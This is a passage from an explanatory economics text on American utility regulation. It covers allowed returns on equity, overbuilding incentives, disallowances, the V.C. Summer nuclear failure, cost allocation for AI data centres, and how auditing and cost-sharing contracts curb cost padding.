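Dunkle Werner and Jarvis try to avoid these faults by comparing each company with itself over time. Their data cover some 3,600 rate cases of American electricity and gas utilities from 1980 to 2022. If a utility's allowed return on equity rises by one percentage point from one rate case to the next while other utilities' returns stay the same, and its plant then grows faster than theirs, the higher return may be the reason. This method removes the effects of a company's permanent features, such as its climate or the fuel it burns, and of national changes in interest rates or technology that affect every company at once.

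Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that an extra percentage point on the return on equity was associated with about 3.4% more plant by the end of the rate case. For a company with $8.3 billion of plant, the average in this part of their data, that is about $280 million. The rate base that the commission approved in the following case was 2.6% higher. Total operating costs did not rise detectably. In the March 2025 version, they summarise the effect on capital as 3–4% and write that a higher return "increases" it. In the 2026 version, they give 2–4% and write that a higher return "corresponds to" more capital.

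The softer verb is probably wise. A commission that wants more building, perhaps for local jobs, might raise the return because the utility has to pay more to finance it, in which case the investment plans would cause the higher return. Or a commission might become friendlier to its utilities and approve both higher returns and more projects. Comparing a company with itself does not rule out either possibility, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis acknowledge both. They looked for an outside event that would shift returns without otherwise affecting investment, but rejected every candidate they considered.

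In the Averch–Johnson model, a firm holds more capital when its allowed return is lower, provided the return stays above the cost of capital. Petersen looked for this pattern and reported it. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis present the opposite finding, that a higher return brings more capital, as potential evidence of the Averch–Johnson effect. The two results are hard to accept as evidence of the same mechanism.

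A simpler account fits the newer result better. A real utility can't add capital without limit, because it has to persuade the commission that each project is needed, and arguing takes time and goodwill. The more it earns on each dollar it invests, the harder it will argue for new projects. This is also what most people mean when they worry that a generous return encourages building.

The detailed figures for electric utilities support the same conclusion. Capital rose most clearly in local distribution networks, by 3.1% for each percentage point of return, while the estimates for power stations and transmission lines were too imprecise to rely on. But the cost of operating the distribution networks also rose, by 4.7%. If the companies had been replacing workers with equipment, that cost should have fallen. It looks more as though they built larger networks and then had to maintain them.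 That could still be overbuilding, but it is not the distorted mix of inputs that Averch and Johnson described.

Some of the growth in the rate base may come from utilities buying existing lines and substations from an affiliate or another company, rather than building new ones. Customers then pay a return on these purchases, but the state has no more equipment than before. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis do not distinguish purchases from new construction, and for this reason take no position on how much capital would be best.

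### How much customers overpay

To estimate the cost, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis had to estimate how far allowed returns exceed what shareholders require, which is harder than measuring the effect of a change in those returns. They used the capital asset pricing model with several sets of assumptions. Their central estimate is that the allowed return on equity has been 2 to 5 percentage points too high for most of the period since the late 1990s. With the high values for risk that American commissions tend to favour, the gap is 0.5 to 2 points. As a cross-check, they found that American commissions have allowed up to 4 points more than British regulators over the past three decades, although British utilities can still raise money.

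The size of the gap depends largely on how far the cost of equity fell as interest rates fell. American commissions have passed on about half of any change in Treasury bond yields, so as yields fell over several decades, allowed returns fell much less. If the return shareholders require fell as far as yields did, the difference is excess profit. If it fell only half as far, there is little excess. A rule that moves the return by half the change in yields, like the one Vermont uses, implies a gap of between zero and one percentage point. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis think it most likely that utilities are overpaid today. They add that assuming a cost of equity high enough to make the gap small would also mean that utilities were badly underpaid in the 1980s and 1990s, when they kept investing heavily.

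The central estimate is that American customers overpaid by an average of $7.2 billion a year over three decades, in 2019 dollars, with a range of $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion. More than four fifths of that was for electricity. Investor-owned utilities sold $204 billion of electricity in 2019, so the overpayment would be around 3% of a typical electricity bill.

Most of this overpayment did not come from overbuilding. Customers would have overpaid by $6.2 billion even if the companies had added no capital in response to the higher return. The extra capital accounts for the remaining $1 billion, and not all of that is waste, since a new substation usually has some use. The $6.2 billion is a transfer from customers to shareholders, which matters a good deal to customers but does not use up steel or labour.

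The extra capital also may not have been excessive. Permits are hard to get, and a company that owns power stations may not want a new line that lets in cheaper competitors. A generous return could partly offset these limits on investment. But it could also keep old equipment in service too long. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis cite work by Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant for the claim that higher regulated returns help polluting plants stay open.

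A commission with limited staff would therefore gain more from setting the return correctly than from looking for surplus equipment. On these figures, a correct return would save customers the whole $7.2 billion, including the part due to extra capital, while a perfect audit of the equipment would save at most $1 billion.

### Signs a regulator can check

Some of the evidence is easy to collect because it comes from the commission's own files. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that the gap between the allowed return and Treasury yields was about 0.14 percentage points wider for each extra year between rate cases. Commissions also rounded the return on equity to a whole number surprisingly often, even though a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars. The return was about 0.3 points lower in cases that went to a full hearing than in cases the parties settled, but settled cases may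 differ in other ways.

Allowed returns were somewhat more generous when wholesale energy was cheap. A doubling of the wholesale price was associated with a gap about 0.2 points smaller. The estimate is only weakly significant, but it fits Joskow's view that commissions care mostly about the price customers see. Commissions may grant a utility's request for a high return when fuel costs are falling because customers' bills don't go up.

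| Sign | What it may show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The allowed return on equity stays put for years while bond yields fall | Adding capital has become more profitable for the firm | What shareholders really require, or whether the firm has built more as a result |
| The firm goes a long time without filing a rate case | It is holding on to a return that has become generous | Whether it has instead cut its costs, which regulatory lag is supposed to reward |
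| The return is a round number | The commission relied on habit or a bargain | Whether the number is too high or too low |
| Plant per kilowatt-hour grows faster than at similar utilities after the return goes up | The firm is responding to the return | Whether customers needed the investment, or whether the firm merely bought existing assets |
| Equipment costs more each year than the fuel or labour it saves | The firm paid too much for efficiency | Whether it needed the plant in the first place |
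| Older plants stand idle or close early | The firm has built more new plant than it needed | Whether demand or technology changed in a way nobody could have foreseen |

The first four tests need little more than a spreadsheet, but they concern the firm's incentives and overall growth. To decide whether a particular plant should have been built, the commission needs engineering estimates of the alternatives, and the firm usually supplies those estimates.

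## Reviewing investments, and deciding who pays for mistaken ones

A utility usually needs the commission's permission before it builds a power plant. The commission can later refuse to let the utility charge customers for some or all of the plant, which regulators call a disallowance. States combine four rules in different ways, and each puts the cost of a wrong forecast on different people.

| Rule | What the commission decides | Who pays if a reasonable forecast proves wrong |
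|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | Whether the public needs the plant | Mostly customers |
| Prudence review | Whether the firm decided reasonably, given what it knew | Customers |
| Used and useful | Whether the plant now serves the public | Shareholders, unless the commission lets them recover part of the cost |
| Charging during construction | How much customers pay before the plant opens | Customers, even if the plant never opens |

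### Approval before construction

A company that owns both the power plants and the wires generally has to obtain a certificate of public convenience and necessity, or certificate of need, before it builds a major plant. The commission also reviews the company's long-term plan, which forecasts demand decades ahead and compares ways of meeting it (Glosser 2026, *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*).

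A bad project is cheapest to stop at this point because the firm has spent little, but the commission also knows least about how it will turn out, and most of what it knows comes from the firm. If demand then falls short, customers will usually pay, because shareholders can fairly object to losing money on a plant the commission agreed was needed. Commissions don't always accept that objection. In one Iowa case, the regulator had encouraged a utility to expand and the decision to build was prudent at the time, but the regulator later adjusted the utility's prices because the utility had too much capacity.

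### Prudence review

In a prudence review, the commission looks at money the firm has already spent and judges whether the decision to spend it was reasonable given what the firm knew, or should have known, at the time. Customers pay for a plant that a sensible forecast justified, even if the demand never arrives, but shareholders pay if the firm was careless, for example by ignoring a much cheaper offer of power from a neighbour. The commission's staff have to reconstruct the decision from documents, which can take a long time.

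The threat of a disallowance can discourage overbuilding even if the commission seldom carries it out, but how well it works depends on the allowed return. Suppose a firm with an 8% cost of capital is considering an unnecessary $100 million plant with a 25-year life. At an allowed return of 12%, customers' payments over the plant's life are worth $128.7 million on the day of the purchase, so the owners gain $28.7 million if the commission accepts the plant and lose $100 million if it disallows the whole cost. On average, they come out ahead unless the chance of disallowance is above about 22%. At an allowed return of 9%, the possible gain is only $7.2 million, and a 7% chance of disallowance is enough to make the expected gain disappear. A commission that keeps the allowed return close to the cost of capital can therefore deter unnecessary building with far fewer disallowances.

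In *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a paper from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, Martin and Peskoe (2025) doubt that the threat has much effect. They write that regulators often let a utility raise its prices when a project runs over budget, and that the utility rarely suffers for mistakes that would cost a competitive business its profits.

### The "used and useful" test

Under the other main test, regulators consider whether the plant now serves customers, regardless of the quality of the investment decision. Baumol and Sidak write in *The Pig in the Python Revisited* that state laws and commissions have relied on this test since the early 20th century. They give as a typical example Pennsylvania's statute, which keeps the cost of a power plant out of customers' prices until the plant is "used and useful in service to the public".

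Supporters of this test compare the utility with a manufacturer in a competitive market, which can't bill customers for an idle machine. A utility whose shareholders pay for surplus plant has a reason to forecast carefully. Opponents answer that the best managers can do is make a reasonable decision with the information they have.

Customers also pay for the protection, because shareholders who bear more risk need a higher return. If the 25-year plant has a 5% chance of being surplus and earning nothing, the return investors need to break even rises from 8% to 8.7%, and at a 10% chance it rises to 9.6%. Customers pay that higher return on every plant that proves useful, so they save money overall only if the test leads the firm to build fewer surplus plants.

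### The nuclear plants of the 1980s

*Commission Treatment of Overcapacity in the Electric Power Industry* (Kaufman, Kelly and Hemphill, 1984) reported that many American electric utilities had generating capacity well above their needs by 1984. Commissions had to decide who would pay for the excess capacity and for nuclear plants that utilities had started and then cancelled. In the disputes of the mid-1980s, few commissions based their decisions solely on whether the investments had been prudent.

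The constitutional question reached the U.S. Supreme Court in a case from Pennsylvania. In 1967, Duquesne Light and other utilities had joined a venture to build seven nuclear units. They cancelled four of them in 1980, after the Arab oil embargo and the Three Mile Island accident. Duquesne asked the state commission to let it collect its spending on the cancelled units from customers over ten years, and the commission agreed. But shortly before the rate case closed, the legislature passed the "used and useful" statute. The commission read the law as keeping the cost out of the rate base while still allowing the ten yearly payments. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the law barred the payments too.

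The commission's plan would have repaid Duquesne about $35 million over ten years, or roughly $3.5 million a year, with no return on the unpaid balance. To an investor who requires 8%, those payments are worth about $23.5 million. Shareholders would therefore have borne about a third of the loss under the plan, but the state court's ruling made them bear all of it.

In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), eight of the nine justices upheld the state court's decision. As in the Hope case, they judged the overall result rather than each step of the calculation. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the $35 million was less than 2% of the value of Duquesne's generating equipment, and that the company still received an overall return of 11.6%. The Court found no proof that this return was too low for the risk. It also refused to make prudence the only constitutional standard, so each state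 may choose its own method as long as the resulting prices allow a reasonable return.

The ruling does not let a state disallow costs without limit, since a loss that threatened a company's finances would be a different case. But it upheld a law passed long after the utilities had committed their money. A firm that expects its state to change the rules this way has good reason to postpone building or ask for a higher return.

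### Whether disallowances can increase overbuilding

Commissions disallow costs partly to discourage overbuilding. Douglas, Garrett and Rhine argue in *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2009) that this can backfire. In the Averch–Johnson model, a firm wants more capital as its allowed return falls towards its cost of capital. A disallowance lowers the return on everything the firm has spent, so it can act like a lower allowed return and encourage more overbuilding.

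The earlier numerical example shows how. With an allowed return of 12% and a cost of capital of 8%, that firm holds $2.83 billion of capital. Suppose the commission disallows one sixth of whatever the firm builds. The firm then earns 12% on five sixths of its spending, or 10% on all of it, and wants $3.72 billion of capital. If the commission disallows a quarter, the firm earns 9% and wants $4.35 billion. At one third it earns only 8%, and its reason to overbuild disappears. (A real firm would reach that point sooner, because it also loses the depreciation on disallowed plant.)

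The argument holds only if the commission disallows about the same share of capital whatever the firm builds and the firm still earns more than its cost of capital after the disallowance. If the commission disallows only surplus plant, the firm loses the whole cost of the surplus and nothing on the rest, so it has a strong reason not to build the surplus.

The argument also assumes that the firm can add as much capital as it wants, and the findings of Dunkle Werner and Jarvis suggest that real utilities cannot. Douglas and colleagues describe their evidence as theoretical. The argument is a good reason for a commission to avoid across-the-board cuts to the rate base, but a weak one for letting a utility keep charging customers for a plant nobody needs.

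### Paying for reactors that never opened

Normally customers start paying for a plant when it opens. Until then the firm finances the work itself, and later adds the financing cost to the rate base. If it spends $1 billion at the start of a five-year project, at 8% a year, about $1.47 billion enters the rate base. Some states let the firm charge customers the financing cost as it arises. Customers then pay $80 million a year during construction, and only $1 billion enters the rate base at the end. Charging early makes it easier for the firm to borrow and lowers later bills, but if the firm abandons the project after five years, customers will have paid $400 million for a plant that never produced electricity.

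South Carolina combined this arrangement with advance approval. In 2007, South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G) and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper asked for a law to help them build two reactors at the V.C. Summer nuclear station. The resulting Base Load Review Act endorsed the plan and let power companies charge customers for it in advance, according to the SC Daily Gazette's *Here's how much SC power customers are still paying* (2024). SCE&G's customers began paying in 2009. A table from the South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff, the state's utility watchdog, shows that the increases approved by 2016 totaled about $445 million a year, or $27 a month on a residential bill. The office had cut the company's requests by only 8%.

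SCE&G, which owned 55% of the project, and Santee Cooper, which owned 45%, abandoned it in July 2017 after spending $9 billion. The next day, executives of SCE&G's parent company, SCANA, told regulators that they would seek the outstanding $5 billion from customers over 60 years (Associated Press, 2017). Utility Dive, a trade publication, warned that the 2007 Act could make it difficult to force SCANA to bear the consequences.

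Customers got some relief in 2018, when the state first cut SCE&G's prices by $367 million a year, cancelling every increase for the reactors since 2011. A later order that year reduced the cut to $300 million. Dominion Energy, which was buying SCANA, agreed to reduce what customers would owe. The commission also ruled that SCE&G's decision to abandon the reactors had been prudent, applying a definition from a law passed that July, as SC Biz News reported. The ruling did not establish that SCE&G had been right to carry on for so long.

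In April 2024, Dominion's customers in the state still had about 15 years of payments to make on $2.3 billion of debt, at just over $8 a month for an average household. Santee Cooper's share of the total debt was $3.6 billion. Because Santee Cooper is state-owned, it had no private shareholders to absorb the loss. Dominion's refunds came to $121 million for 1.1 million current and former customers, and the SC Daily Gazette found that some cheques were for only a few cents.

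The failure involved misconduct as well as bad luck. SCANA and SCE&G agreed to pay a $25 million penalty, among other payments, to settle federal charges that they had made false and misleading statements about the project, according to The Bond Buyer's *South Carolina utilities settle SEC charges over nuclear project*. Stephen Byrne, a former SCANA executive, pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, the American Nuclear Society reported. A commission that approves a project in advance depends on the company to report problems honestly, but a company already collecting money from customers has less reason to do so.

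*Developing Nuclear Energy with Advanced Cost Recovery*, a note in the *South Carolina Law Review*, argues for keeping early payment but adding oversight, because nuclear plants are hard to finance without early payment. Regulators could, for example, approve spending in stages, so that customers are committed only to the next stage and the firm has to justify the rest with a new forecast.

### Building for data centres

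Utilities are again planning a great deal of construction, now for data centres that train and run AI models. In January 2024, one consultancy expected data centres to add 16 gigawatts of demand by 2030, Martin and Peskoe report. By the end of that year, forecasts ran as high as 65 gigawatts. (One gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes.)

A high forecast helps the utility. If the firm with a $10 billion rate base persuades its commission that it needs $2 billion of new plants and lines, its yearly return at 8% rises from $800 million to $960 million. The forecast can also attract investors before construction starts. Even a forecast the utility believes may be far too high, because developers approach several utilities with the same project, and confidentiality makes the duplicates hard to detect. In *Boom or bust* (2025), a Brookings Institution commentary, Klaus and MacCarthy quote a former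 Google engineering director who estimated that utilities receive five to ten times as many connection requests as there are data centres being built.

Commissions are now deciding what counts as a prudent response to such forecasts. Glosser writes that a strict standard leads utilities to demand firm commitments from developers before building, whereas a lenient one speeds up construction but puts existing customers at greater risk of paying for it if the demand doesn't appear.

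Existing customers can also pay for data centres that do open. Many large customers negotiate special contracts with the utility. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on such contracts for data centres and found that commissions frequently approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. If the contract price is too low, the utility can try to recover the difference from its other customers in its next rate case. Duke Energy planned to do this after it gave a large customer (not a data centre) a $325 million discount, and the plan became public only because a competitor sued. Since most data-centre contracts are confidential, outsiders can't measure how often they shift costs to other customers. Martin and Peskoe acknowledge that a data centre could in theory pay too much.

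The costs of regional transmission lines are easier to trace. In 2023, PJM, the grid operator for an area from New Jersey to Chicago and North Carolina, approved $5 billion of new lines, partly because old power plants were closing and partly because of data centres, mainly in Virginia. It assigned about a tenth of the cost to Maryland's utilities, which charge about two thirds of their transmission costs to households. Maryland households will therefore pay roughly $330 million. They benefit somewhat from a more reliable grid but did little to create the need for the lines.

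Utilities and other supporters of data centres reply that large customers can lower everyone's bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle Group found some support for this for the years 2019 to 2024, when utilities had spare capacity and could spread their fixed costs over more sales. Klaus and MacCarthy object that the spare capacity is running out. They report that one of the study's authors agreed that the cost of adding capacity could raise other customers' bills.

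Both sides can be right. Take the earlier example of a firm that sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours at an average of 12 cents. A data centre buys another 4 billion at 8 cents, paying $320 million a year, and the fuel and other running costs of supplying it are $160 million. (All the figures are invented and leave out taxes.)

| Situation | Extra cost to the utility | Paid by the data centre | Other customers' average price |
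|---|---|---|---|
| The utility has spare capacity | $160 million | $320 million | 11.2 cents |
| It has to build $2 billion of new plant | $400 million | $320 million | 12.4 cents |
| It builds the plant and the data centre never opens | $240 million | Nothing | 13.2 cents |

The $240 million is the first year's return (at 8%) and depreciation (over 25 years) on the new plant. So a price that helps other customers while the utility has spare capacity can hurt them once it has to build.

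### Special tariffs, Idaho's law and the companies' pledge

Special tariffs for large customers are meant to keep other customers from paying these costs. In November 2025, Virginia's regulator created a separate class for customers that need 25 megawatts or more. They must sign contracts of at least 14 years, provide collateral, and pay at least 85% of the contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60% of the generation costs, even if they use less power (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026, *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*). Ohio's regulator approved ten-year contracts for AEP's large data-centre customers, with a minimum charge based on 85% of the capacity they reserve. Such terms also improve forecasts, because a developer who has to pay for unused capacity is less likely to reserve it from several utilities.

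Idaho's House Bill 911, due to take effect in July 2026, goes further on cost. Glosser explains that any new customer needing more than 50 megawatts must have a commission-approved contract. The contract must pass a "no harm" test and make the customer pay its full share of the plants, lines and substations that the utility would not otherwise need. The customer must also provide enough financial security to protect others if it shrinks or leaves. The commission will still have to decide what counts as a full share. For example, a utility that builds for a data centre also needs extra reserve capacity, some of which may benefit everyone.

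None of these rules removes the risk completely. If a data centre in the table closes and the new plant is all generation, Virginia's 60% minimum would cover $144 million of the $240 million, and other customers would owe the remaining $96 million. Gas plants typically run for 30 years, so when a 14-year contract ends, customers have paid depreciation on less than half of the plant's cost. A tariff also protects only the utility's own customers. Neighbouring utilities told Ohio's regulator that if AEP built transmission lines for data centres that never came, their customers would still owe part of the cost under PJM's formula.

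The largest AI companies have accepted in principle that they should pay. On March 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised to build, bring or buy the generation they need and to cover the grid upgrades their data centres require. They also promised to negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not they use the power. Klaus and MacCarthy consider the pledge a workable basis for protecting other customers, but only if states turn it into enforceable rules. (Brookings, which published their commentary, receives donations from four of the signatories.) By July 2026, only some states had adopted parts of the pledge.

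The pledge only partly changes the utility's incentives. If a data centre company pays for a plant that the utility finances and owns, the utility still earns a return on it and so gains from a high forecast. If the company builds its own plant, the utility has less to add to its rate base. Martin and Peskoe say that connecting data centres directly to existing nuclear plants would likewise deprive utilities of profitable construction, which may partly explain why utilities have fought such plans.

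## Auditing operating costs for waste and padding

A utility earns no return on operating costs, so it gains nothing by overspending on them, but it also has little reason to economise. If a firm spends $1,000 million a year and could run just as well on $900 million, its customers pay the extra $100 million unless the commission can find it among thousands of legitimate items.

### Slack, perquisites and false charges

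Managers may not try hard to cut costs. They might keep an old maintenance contract to avoid a quarrel over renegotiating it, or leave a badly run plant alone. Every invoice is genuine, so an accountant who checks the books will find nothing wrong. To find this waste, the commission has to compare the firm's costs with those of similar firms, but the firm can always reply that its territory is hillier or its equipment older.

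Managers may also spend money on things they enjoy, such as a large staff, high pay and comfortable travel. Economists call this "expense preference". *Regulation as a System of Incentives* (Czamanski, Henderson and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Department of Energy, explains why utilities might be prone to it. In most industries, a manager who wastes money risks losing customers to cheaper rivals, attracting a takeover, damaging their career and paying more to raise capital. A regulated monopoly lacks some of these pressures. An auditor can question individual expense claims and compare pay and staffing with other firms, but it is hard to prove that a department of 60 people needed only 45.

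Cost padding means incurring or reporting unnecessary costs because customers will pay them. It includes needless perquisites and charges for things customers never received. Military buyers, who often set prices from a supplier's costs, have the same problem. In one dispute, the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals found that McDonnell-Douglas had failed to disclose its actual manufacturing hours and the latest prices of the parts it bought. The board decided that the government was entitled to a price reduction of $54,235. An auditor can catch this kind of padding by comparing the firm's claimed costs with time sheets and suppliers' quotations, if the firm hands them over.

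A utility can also pad its costs without inventing expenses if its parent company owns unregulated businesses. Suppose the utility and an unregulated affiliate share a head office that costs $20 million a year, and the office staff spend 40% of their time on the utility. If the parent charges 60% of the office's costs to the utility, customers pay $4 million a year towards the affiliate's costs. The parent could also have the utility buy a service from the affiliate for $12 million when an outside company would charge $10 million. The spending is real in both cases, so the auditor has to examine how the companies divide it.

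| Source of the excess | Audit that can find it | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Managers do not try to cut costs | Comparing costs with those of similar firms | Waste that the similar firms share |
| Managers spend on staff, pay and perquisites | Reviewing expense claims, and comparing staffing and pay | Surplus posts with plausible duties |
| The firm reports costs it did not have | Checking claims against invoices, time sheets and deliveries | False records that a supplier helps to produce |
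| The parent moves costs from an affiliate to the utility | Checking contracts with affiliates against market prices, and shared costs against actual use | Shared costs that have no obviously right division |

### How much of a saving the firm keeps

The commission can rely less on audits if the firm itself gains from cutting costs. A general payment rule shows how strong that incentive is:

payment = a + (1 − b)C

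Here C is the firm's reported cost, a is a fixed sum, and b is the share of cost the firm bears. After paying its costs, the firm has a − bC left, so each dollar it saves adds b dollars to its profit. Customers repay every dollar of cost if b is 0, while at b = 1 the firm receives a fixed price and keeps everything it saves.

Suppose the managers of the firm with $1,000 million of costs can save x million dollars a year, but the long hours and arguments this takes are as bad for them as losing x²/200 million dollars. Saving the first million causes them almost no trouble, but saving the hundredth causes about a million dollars' worth. If the managers weigh the firm's profit against their own trouble, they will keep cutting until the profit from saving another million no longer exceeds the trouble it causes, which happens at x = 100b.

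| Share of cost the firm bears (b) | Yearly saving | Managers' trouble | Saving net of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.25 | $25 million | $3.1 million | $21.9 million |
| 0.5 | $50 million | $12.5 million | $37.5 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

When the regulator repays all of a firm's costs, even an easy saving is not worth the managers' effort. But the regulator can get most of the benefit of a fixed price without setting one, because a firm that bears half its costs achieves three quarters of the possible net saving.

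Under rate-of-return regulation, regulatory lag restores part of the incentive to cut costs that full repayment would remove, because the firm keeps any saving until the next rate case. Suppose the firm finds a permanent saving just after a rate case. At a discount rate of 8%, it keeps 14% of the saving's total value if the next case comes two years later, and 32% if it comes after five. Lag at these typical intervals is roughly equivalent to a b of 0.14 to 0.32, so managers in the example would save $14 million to $32 million of the possible $100 million.

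The incentive to cut costs fades as the next rate case approaches. A saving made one year before the case is worth only 7% of its full value to the firm, so managers may prefer to wait until the commission has set the new prices. They may even let costs rise during the test year. There is also no lag for costs that customers repay automatically between cases, as they often do for fuel. Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram judge in *Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (2007) that lag generally has a limited effect except when inflation is rapid.

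### Letting the firm choose its contract

A fixed price gives the firm the strongest reason to save, but the regulator has to set that price without knowing how cheaply the firm could operate. Suppose the firm's costs before any effort to save are either $1,000 million or $950 million, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The managers can make the same savings as before, and the payment has to cover the firm's costs and compensate the managers for their effort.

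A fixed price has to be at least $950 million to cover the high-cost firm's $900 million of remaining costs and $50 million for the effort of cutting costs. The low-cost firm would then make a $50 million profit just because its costs were lower to begin with. Repaying all of a firm's costs avoids that profit, but then neither type of firm makes any effort to cut them.

The regulator can do better by offering a choice between a fixed price of $925 million and a contract in which the firm bears half its costs. The low-cost firm can take the fixed price, save the full $100 million and keep a profit of $25 million. The cost-sharing contract would give it the same profit, so the regulator should raise the fixed price slightly to make the firm prefer it. The high-cost firm would lose $25 million at the fixed price, so it chooses the cost-sharing contract and saves $50 million.

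| What the regulator offers | Paid to the high-cost firm | Paid to the low-cost firm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repayment | $1,000 million | $950 million | $975 million |
| A single fixed price | $950 million | $950 million | $950 million |
| A choice of contracts | $962.5 million | $925 million | $943.75 million |

The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out the general theory behind this. A firm that knows it can produce cheaply will accept a fixed price, while a firm with higher costs will ask customers to share them. The regulator deliberately gives the high-cost firm a weaker incentive to cut costs than it otherwise would. If that firm bore more of its costs, it would work harder to reduce them, but the cost-sharing contract would also become more attractive to the low-cost firm, which would then demand a higher fixed price.

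In the example, the choice saves customers only $6.25 million on average compared with the single fixed price. To design the choice, the regulator had to know both possible cost levels, their probabilities and how much trouble each saving would cause. A commission that guessed these badly could easily lose more than that.

### Why padding needs an auditor as well

The payment rule also determines how much padding costs the firm. Suppose an executive would pay $600 to fly first class, and the better seat costs the utility an extra $1,000. If the firm is fully repaid, the seat costs it nothing. If the firm bears half its costs, the seat costs it $500, which is still less than the seat is worth to the executive. The seat would cost the firm more than it is worth to the executive only if the firm bore more than 60% of its costs.

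An audit can deter this waste. Suppose the commission has a 40% chance of spotting the ticket and refusing to let customers pay for it. If the firm bears half its costs, it can now expect to recover only $300, so the seat costs it $700 on average and the executive flies economy. If the firm is normally repaid in full, the same audit isn't enough, because the seat costs it only $400 on average.

Costs moved from an affiliate are harder to deter. If the parent charges $1,000 of the affiliate's costs to the utility, it gains whatever the utility's customers repay. If the commission finds the charge and disallows it, the parent loses nothing, so disallowance alone does not deter the attempt. With full repayment and a 40% chance of detection, the parent gains $600 on average, and only a fine of more than $1,500 would make the attempt unprofitable.

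Laffont and Tirole (1992), in *Cost Padding, Auditing and Collusion*, find that a regulator who can't audit for padding has to use a fixed price, which makes the firm bear all its costs. With imperfect audits, the best contract makes the firm bear only part of its costs, though a larger part than if audits were perfect. Good auditing therefore lets the regulator share costs with the firm, and so leave less profit to a firm that happens to be cheap to run.

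Auditors may also collude with the firm. According to Laffont and Tirole, this risk has an ambiguous effect on the best contract for controlling padding. A firm that bears most of its costs has less padding to hide, but it has more profit at stake and will try harder to suppress the evidence. If the auditor is instead checking how hard managers work, the risk of collusion always favours weaker incentives.

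The allowed return also affects padding. Czamanski and colleagues discuss a model by Crew and Kleindorfer in which managers value both profit and a large staff. If the commission can detect all waste, it can safely reduce the return to the cost of capital. If it can't, a return that low leaves the firm with no profit however it behaves, so its managers sacrifice no profit by hiring more people. The monopoly in the earlier numerical example could make $160 million a year without regulation. Its managers could charge the same price, spend the $160 million on extra staff and report no profit. Czamanski and colleagues therefore hypothesize that cutting profits becomes counterproductive beyond some point, which is a good reason for a commission to improve its audits before it lowers the return.

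### Power plants that had to compete

For a long time there was little good evidence of how much regulated firms wasted on operations. In 1980, Czamanski and colleagues looked for signs of expense preference in studies by Courville, Spann, Petersen, Boyes and others. McKay had already found several of these studies unreliable as tests for excess capital. Czamanski and colleagues acknowledged that nobody fully knew how much waste there was or what it cost society.

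Better evidence came from the reforms of the 1990s, when many states began requiring power plants to compete to sell their electricity. A plant's owner would then keep what it saved, instead of passing it to customers at the next rate case. Fabrizio and colleagues followed large fossil-fuel plants from 1981 to 1999. They compared privately owned plants in states that passed restructuring laws with those in other states, adjusting for each plant's usual costs and for changes that affected every plant in a given year.

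Once hearings on reform began, plants in restructuring states used about 3% fewer employees for the same output and spent about 5% less on everything except fuel. Compared with plants owned by governments and co-operatives, which the reforms mostly left alone, they used about 6% fewer employees and spent about 12% less. The larger figures may be more accurate if the owners of private plants everywhere cut costs because they feared competition, but they would be too high if the public plants became more expensive for unrelated reasons.

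The result depends on measuring the change from the time of a state's hearings. When Fabrizio and colleagues measured it from the date the state passed its law, the effects were smaller and no longer distinguishable from zero. They suggest that plants had already made savings between the hearings and the law. If so, the prospect of competition was enough to start the cuts.

The savings came mostly from plants that had used unusually large numbers of workers and amounts of materials before the reforms. Those plants cut both by about 10% to 12%, while low-cost plants barely changed. Several utility managers told Fabrizio and colleagues that their firms had identified the expensive plants and tried to bring them into line with better ones. The industry had shared detailed operating data long before the reforms, so managers could have made the same comparisons earlier, but they had no reason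 to act on them.

This looks more like slack than deliberate padding, though the accounts aren't enough to be sure. Non-fuel spending includes maintenance, so some of the savings may also have come from postponing necessary work. Fabrizio and colleagues found no measurable improvement in fuel use, but their data could not reliably detect an improvement as small as half a percent, which would still have been worthwhile.

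### Nuclear reactors after their sale

Nuclear plants offer a simpler test because a reactor's owner should want to run it as much as possible. Fuel is cheap, and the staff are on site whether or not the reactor is running. At typical wholesale prices, a 2,000-megawatt plant that operates 85% of the time instead of 80% earns another $52 million a year, almost all of it profit.

A regulated utility received little of that money. If its reactor was out of service, it ran more expensive plants and customers paid the difference. The commission could in theory refuse to let the utility pass on the cost of a badly run reactor, but this rarely happened. Every nuclear plant has problems sometimes, and a commission can't easily tell bad management from bad luck. It also doesn't want to seem to punish a utility for shutting down a reactor as a precaution.

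Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, compared these reactors with the rest, using 40 years of monthly records for every American reactor. Deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. Davis and Wolfram valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year. The new owners often ran several reactors, but this explained very little of the improvement.

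That is a large gain for an industry that built no new plants to achieve it. An audit of invoices would not have found the lost output, because a long refuelling outage can be wasteful even if every bill is correct. (Automatic emergency shutdowns, a crude measure of safety, did not become more common.)

A regulator can also reward output without requiring a sale. From 1988, California paid the owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant a fixed rate for each kilowatt-hour it produced, and the plant's output rose substantially. Other states tried less direct incentives, with mixed results.

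### Health insurers with a capped margin

American health insurers provide evidence from the opposite case, in which a new rule weakened the incentive to control costs. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical claims in the individual and small-group markets, and 85% in the large-group market. Insurers that spend less must refund the difference to their customers.

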